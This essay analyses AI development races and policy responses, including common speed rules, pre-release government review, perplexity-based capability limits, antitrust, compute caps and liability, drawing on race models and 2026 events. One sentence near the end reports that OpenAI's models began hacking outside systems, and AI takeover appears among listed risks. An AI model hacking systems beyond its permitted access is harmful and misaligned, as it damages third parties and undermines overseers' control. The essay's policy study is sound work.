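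Under Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person may not value extra options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets with a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. For someone with the risk function r(x) = x², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so they would rather have no civilisation there.

Humanity could end civilisation on its own planet now, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to end it on both planets. The theory values acting now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it might prevent a second unacceptable gamble. Waiting adds the possibility of two empty planets, worth 0, which reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to reject the theory.

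Waiting is also worth little if people don't learn anything in the meantime. The most direct way to find out how another frontier developer would affect the risk is to let one enter, but that step is hard to undo. Experiments in which people or AI systems race against different numbers of rivals can be repeated without adding a developer to the real race, although they provide weaker evidence.

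## What the mechanisms imply for managing the risk

A government worried about a race between AI developers can try to change how many there are. It can also limit their speed, tax the winner or require more safety work. Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how much the choice of policy matters. The table starts with three labs racing at full speed and applies one policy at a time.

| Policy | Computing power each racing lab spends on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
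|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of an ideal common rule | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One of the three labs leaves | 11% | 53% |
| The prize for winning shrinks by two-thirds | 8% | 49% |
| A common rule delays arrival by at most 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| A common rule has no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |
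| Every lab publishes its capability findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

The starting figure of 75% is the upper end of Gan's range. The model also leaves out dictatorship, so it cannot show the main drawback of having fewer developers.

### Merging projects or capping entry

With fewer developers, rivalry is weaker and there are fewer separate projects that could fail. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some environments. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

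The order of mergers and subsidies matters because extra resources make the race safer only below the critical market size. Subsidising chips while there are many developers could therefore make the race more dangerous, while the same subsidy after a round of mergers could pay for safety work.

If Polborn is right that two is usually the worst number of developers, merging three into two would increase the risk. Merging all three into one would bring the dangers of a single project. Forethought describes a further, political danger that if the United States merged its projects to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead.

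American policy currently leans the other way. In March 2026, the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### Common rules on speed

A common rule removes both the contest and the hazard externality. But Gan's ideal rule would almost stop capability research and make the takeoff last 69 months, which few governments would accept. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would still cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

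The benefit of a speed limit depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. In Gan's calibration, even a common rule would not slow the labs down if researchers learned nothing. A speed limit therefore needs a serious safety research programme alongside it.

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same restraint achieves as a rule for all labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint, because in their model rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly promises to.

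In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a losing lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times that amount, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals have reason to speed up, because their better chance of winning makes a further head start more valuable. So the more developers there are, the less likely one company's caution is to spread.

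A voluntary agreement among all the labs would not last, because each could gain by secretly speeding up. A RAND model of the race suggests that labs will have an incentive to speed up until they coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks.

The rule would also have to deal with foreign rivals. People who want their country to race often assume that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In one version of this view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing brings large risks for the winner too. If those risks reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, a country that expected restraint from its rival would have no reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain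 to race, but they think countries can influence whether their opponents race.

Gan states four limits of the model. First, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, whatever its rivals do, and income from customers doesn't count. Second, computing power grows on its own, and the model ignores foreign access to American research. Third, safety researchers don't learn faster when total computing power grows. Fourth, the figures describe a scenario and are not measurements. The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months.

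### The White House accord and government review

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

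The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. However, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) have not signed it, which matters a great deal if one failure is enough to ruin everything.

Government review addresses a different problem, which is that the most optimistic company may release a model that no other company thinks is safe. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

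Requiring a second opinion before a release can reduce the risk of harm. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, at least one of five developers approved a harmful release 58% of the time. If an independent reviewer with the same error rate also had to approve it, the figure would fall to about 9%. However, the reviewer would also block 16% of good releases.

The order itself gives nobody a veto, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such pressure makes the programme voluntary in name only and invites executive overreach. This safeguard against reckless companies also concentrates power, because a president who can stop any company's model could do so to punish a critic as well as to protect the public.

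Secrecy makes the problem worse. In September 2026, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the White House to release the framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were private. If only the largest companies know what reviewers want, the review could unintentionally limit entry. When the leaders are only two or three months apart, even a 30-day delay could change who is ahead if the review applied to some companies and not others.

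### Limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

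In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out three drawbacks. The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the measure ignores.

Models could still improve substantially under a limit on perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading closed models, the limit might slow progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 14 points a year to about seven. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, is unsure whether the result would transfer, especially once companies had a strong reason to look for other ways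 to improve.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Race models suggest that it is safer for companies to know who has stopped than to know who is ahead. An auditor could therefore confirm that every company is below the limit without revealing which is closest to it.

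### The conflict with competition law

Antitrust authorities usually suspect a cartel when competitors agree to produce less, and a joint pause by AI developers is an agreement to hold back better products. Sharing safety findings is easier to defend, but legal uncertainty discourages even that. According to the online journal Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about a newly discovered risk.

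American guidelines from 2000 described some kinds of collaboration that the agencies would normally leave alone. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines, a decision that ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, a step that the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, welcomed.

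Collaboration between labs could bring some of the benefits of a merger. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that collaboration reduces enmity between labs by giving each a stake in the others' safety. In the simplest case of the 2013 race model, halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. A safety partnership might therefore make a race less dangerous without giving one company more power.

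Companies could also use a pause to keep out newcomers or raise prices. Gan's model supports treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A public law setting the limits would be safer than a private agreement. Industry support for such a law is weak evidence of its quality, because the same law can both relieve companies of dangerous pressure and protect them from competitors.

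### A publicly backed cautious developer

Besides encouraging private rivals to slow down, a public developer that puts safety first might build advanced AI before a reckless company does. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is moving towards a similar approach.

The 2013 race model suggests that a careful developer should have a clear lead. If everyone's capability is public and enmity is 0.5, a developer that leads by 0.1 can take only a fifth of the possible precautions, while one that leads by 0.5 can take them all. Public money that creates one more close competitor may therefore help much less than money that puts a careful developer well ahead.

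But a large lead also makes a takeover possible. The project might not stay cautious after an election or a military crisis, and fewer outsiders could resist a government that owned the most powerful AI. Giving different bodies control of the project's money, models and safety decisions would make abuse harder but slow the project somewhat.

### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power may slow labs only modestly, though it looks practical because chips are easier to count than ideas. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing power that labs use for research. Halving that computing power would delay the end of an 18-month takeoff by about four months.

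The labs could also move chips from serving customers to research. If a limit halved each lab's total computing power, the labs in the model would raise the share they use for research from 50% to the 95% maximum and finish only about nine days later. Real companies would be more reluctant to do this, because customers pay for much of their research, but a looser limit might still hurt customers more than it slowed the race. A limit on research computing alone would work better if inspectors could tell it apart from the computing used to serve customers.

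A limit that suits a race among many firms may also be harmful after a merger, when the remaining firms could have spent the extra resources on safety.

### Publishing findings

If every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up the whole industry, so each lab would have to consider the full danger. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

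In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A lab that published six months late would keep a head start that improved its odds against each rival by about 57%. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Criminals could use the findings too. The model does not include this danger, which matters most if a single misuse can cause a catastrophe.

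Publishing safety findings lets one developer's success protect the others and usually helps criminals less than publishing capability research does, although it doesn't remove the prize for coming first. Governments could therefore start by requiring developers to publish safety findings, and require them to publish capability research only if there were good reason to think that the race was a greater danger than criminal misuse.

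### Lowering the prize for coming first

A smaller prize for winning weakens the temptation to hurry and to gamble. In Gan's model, a tax has to fall on the extra gains from winning to have this effect. A tax at the same rate on all profits would change nothing, because it would shrink the winner's and losers' rewards in the same proportion.

Bova and colleagues study one proposal, a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share extreme profits. Another, from the online discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, is an extra 10% tax on gains above a trillion dollars. In Gan's model, taking 10% of the prize would lower each lab's hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.9% a month, so a tax would have to be far larger to slow the race much. Neither measure would deter a government that wanted military power.

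Making companies pay for harm gives them a reason to consider dangers they currently ignore. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculates how much a single company should pay so that it makes the choices that are best for society. If consumers gain three times as much from safe AI as the company does, the company gets a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm from unsafe AI. With two companies, this is not enough, because each may still release its AI too early to beat the other.

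No court could collect damages after human extinction. Liability for near misses could still work if regulators can detect them and the companies can pay.

### Making failures less alike

Requiring developers to use independent safety methods makes their failures less correlated. Choi and colleagues give another reason for the requirement, which is that similar technology can make companies hurry. Releasing early takes customers from a rival only if both companies' AIs turn out to be safe, so a head start is more valuable when similar technology makes that more likely. If each AI is 80% likely to be safe, both are safe 64% of the time when their risks are independent and 80% of the time when the risks are identical.

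The model has two companies that can withdraw an unsafe product, so it applies better to early accidents than to extinction. It can also produce the opposite problem, in which each company waits for the other to test the technology on the public.

Independent methods have a drawback if some of them are worse. In the earlier example, five developers shared a method with a hidden flaw, and the chance that at least three of them failed was 5.1%. With independent methods, each developer's chance of failure would have to rise from 10% to about 19% for at least three failures to be as likely. But if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, independent methods make catastrophe more likely than the shared method does, even if each developer's chance of failure stays at 10%.

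A safer first step is to vary how AIs are tested. Companies could keep their best training methods while outside testers look for flaws using different tools, data and assumptions. This would help find shared mistakes without forcing anyone to build a less reliable AI.

### Safeguards that help whatever the number

Better security, closer monitoring and plans for shutting down a dangerous model make each developer less likely to cause a catastrophe. Faster vaccine development and software repair limit the damage if a developer fails anyway. A government can support all these measures without deciding whether three developers are better than eight.

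Racing between labs offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 32% if the labs kept the same speed. But they would race faster in response, so it would fall only to 44%. Safer technology helps more under a common rule. With a quarter of all computing power devoted to safety, the risk is 54% if the labs race and 4% if they follow the rule.

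No single safeguard protects against every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five largely separate ones: takeover by AI, misuse by people, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual loss of control. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%, and removing one danger would still leave it at 19%.

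### Why the average is a poor guide to the worst cases

A mean score counts catastrophes in proportion to their probability, but nobody can measure that probability well, and ordinary experience provides little evidence about it. Even 300 independent tests without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a rate just below that, a system that makes thousands of important decisions could still fail dozens of times.

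Small probabilities can also justify large spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $5,000 per person a year.

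Analysts who care about bad outcomes can use expected shortfall, the average score in the worst part of the distribution. For example, policy A might have a 5% chance of a future that scores 0 and otherwise score 0.63, while policy B might have a 20% chance of a future that scores 0.4 and otherwise score 0.65.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | 0.40 |
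| Average of the worst 20% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The two policies have the same mean outcome. Policy B is better in the worst 5% of outcomes, but policy A is better in the worst 20%, so people need to agree on the cutoff before they see the results.

Expected shortfall can also stay the same when the risk of catastrophe falls sharply. If a catastrophe scores 0, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 0 both in Gan's race, where the risk is 75%, and under the common rule, where it is 6%. It is therefore better to report the probability of catastrophe separately and use expected shortfall to compare the futures that avoid catastrophe, some of which could still be dictatorships.

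### Indicators to watch

Different mechanisms would leave different traces in how companies behave.

| Mechanism | What we would expect to see if it dominates | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry over speed | Companies cut testing or move chips to research after a rival's release | Common rules on speed |
| Gambling | Developers that fall behind adopt untested methods more often than leaders | A smaller prize for first place |
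| Careless outliers | A few companies with weak safeguards cause most of the serious incidents | Minimum standards and review before release |
| Shared flaws | The same dangerous behaviour appears in several companies' models | Independent methods and checks |
| Shared safety knowledge | Rivals quickly adopt one another's safety methods | Publishing safety findings, with less need to limit entry |
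| Concentration of power | One developer's internal models pull far ahead and it stops selling access to them | Outside oversight and support for rivals |

The close public rankings at the end of 2026 are some evidence against an imminent takeover by one company. But a regulator would also need to know how far each company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how much computing power each company uses for research, safety and serving customers.

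Incident counts also need careful interpretation. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI has the second-highest score in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the danger doesn't come only from low-scoring companies. But a company with more users and more journalists watching it will have more known incidents, so a fair comparison would use serious incidents per million hours of use and the same reporting rules for every company.

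Regulators could compare how companies behave before and after one enters the market, leaves it or merges with another. Suppose average testing time fell from 60 days to 40 after a newcomer arrived. Rivalry would be a good explanation only if testing time had not already been falling just as fast. To make this comparison possible, companies would have to start recording their testing times and research spending before the next newcomer arrives.
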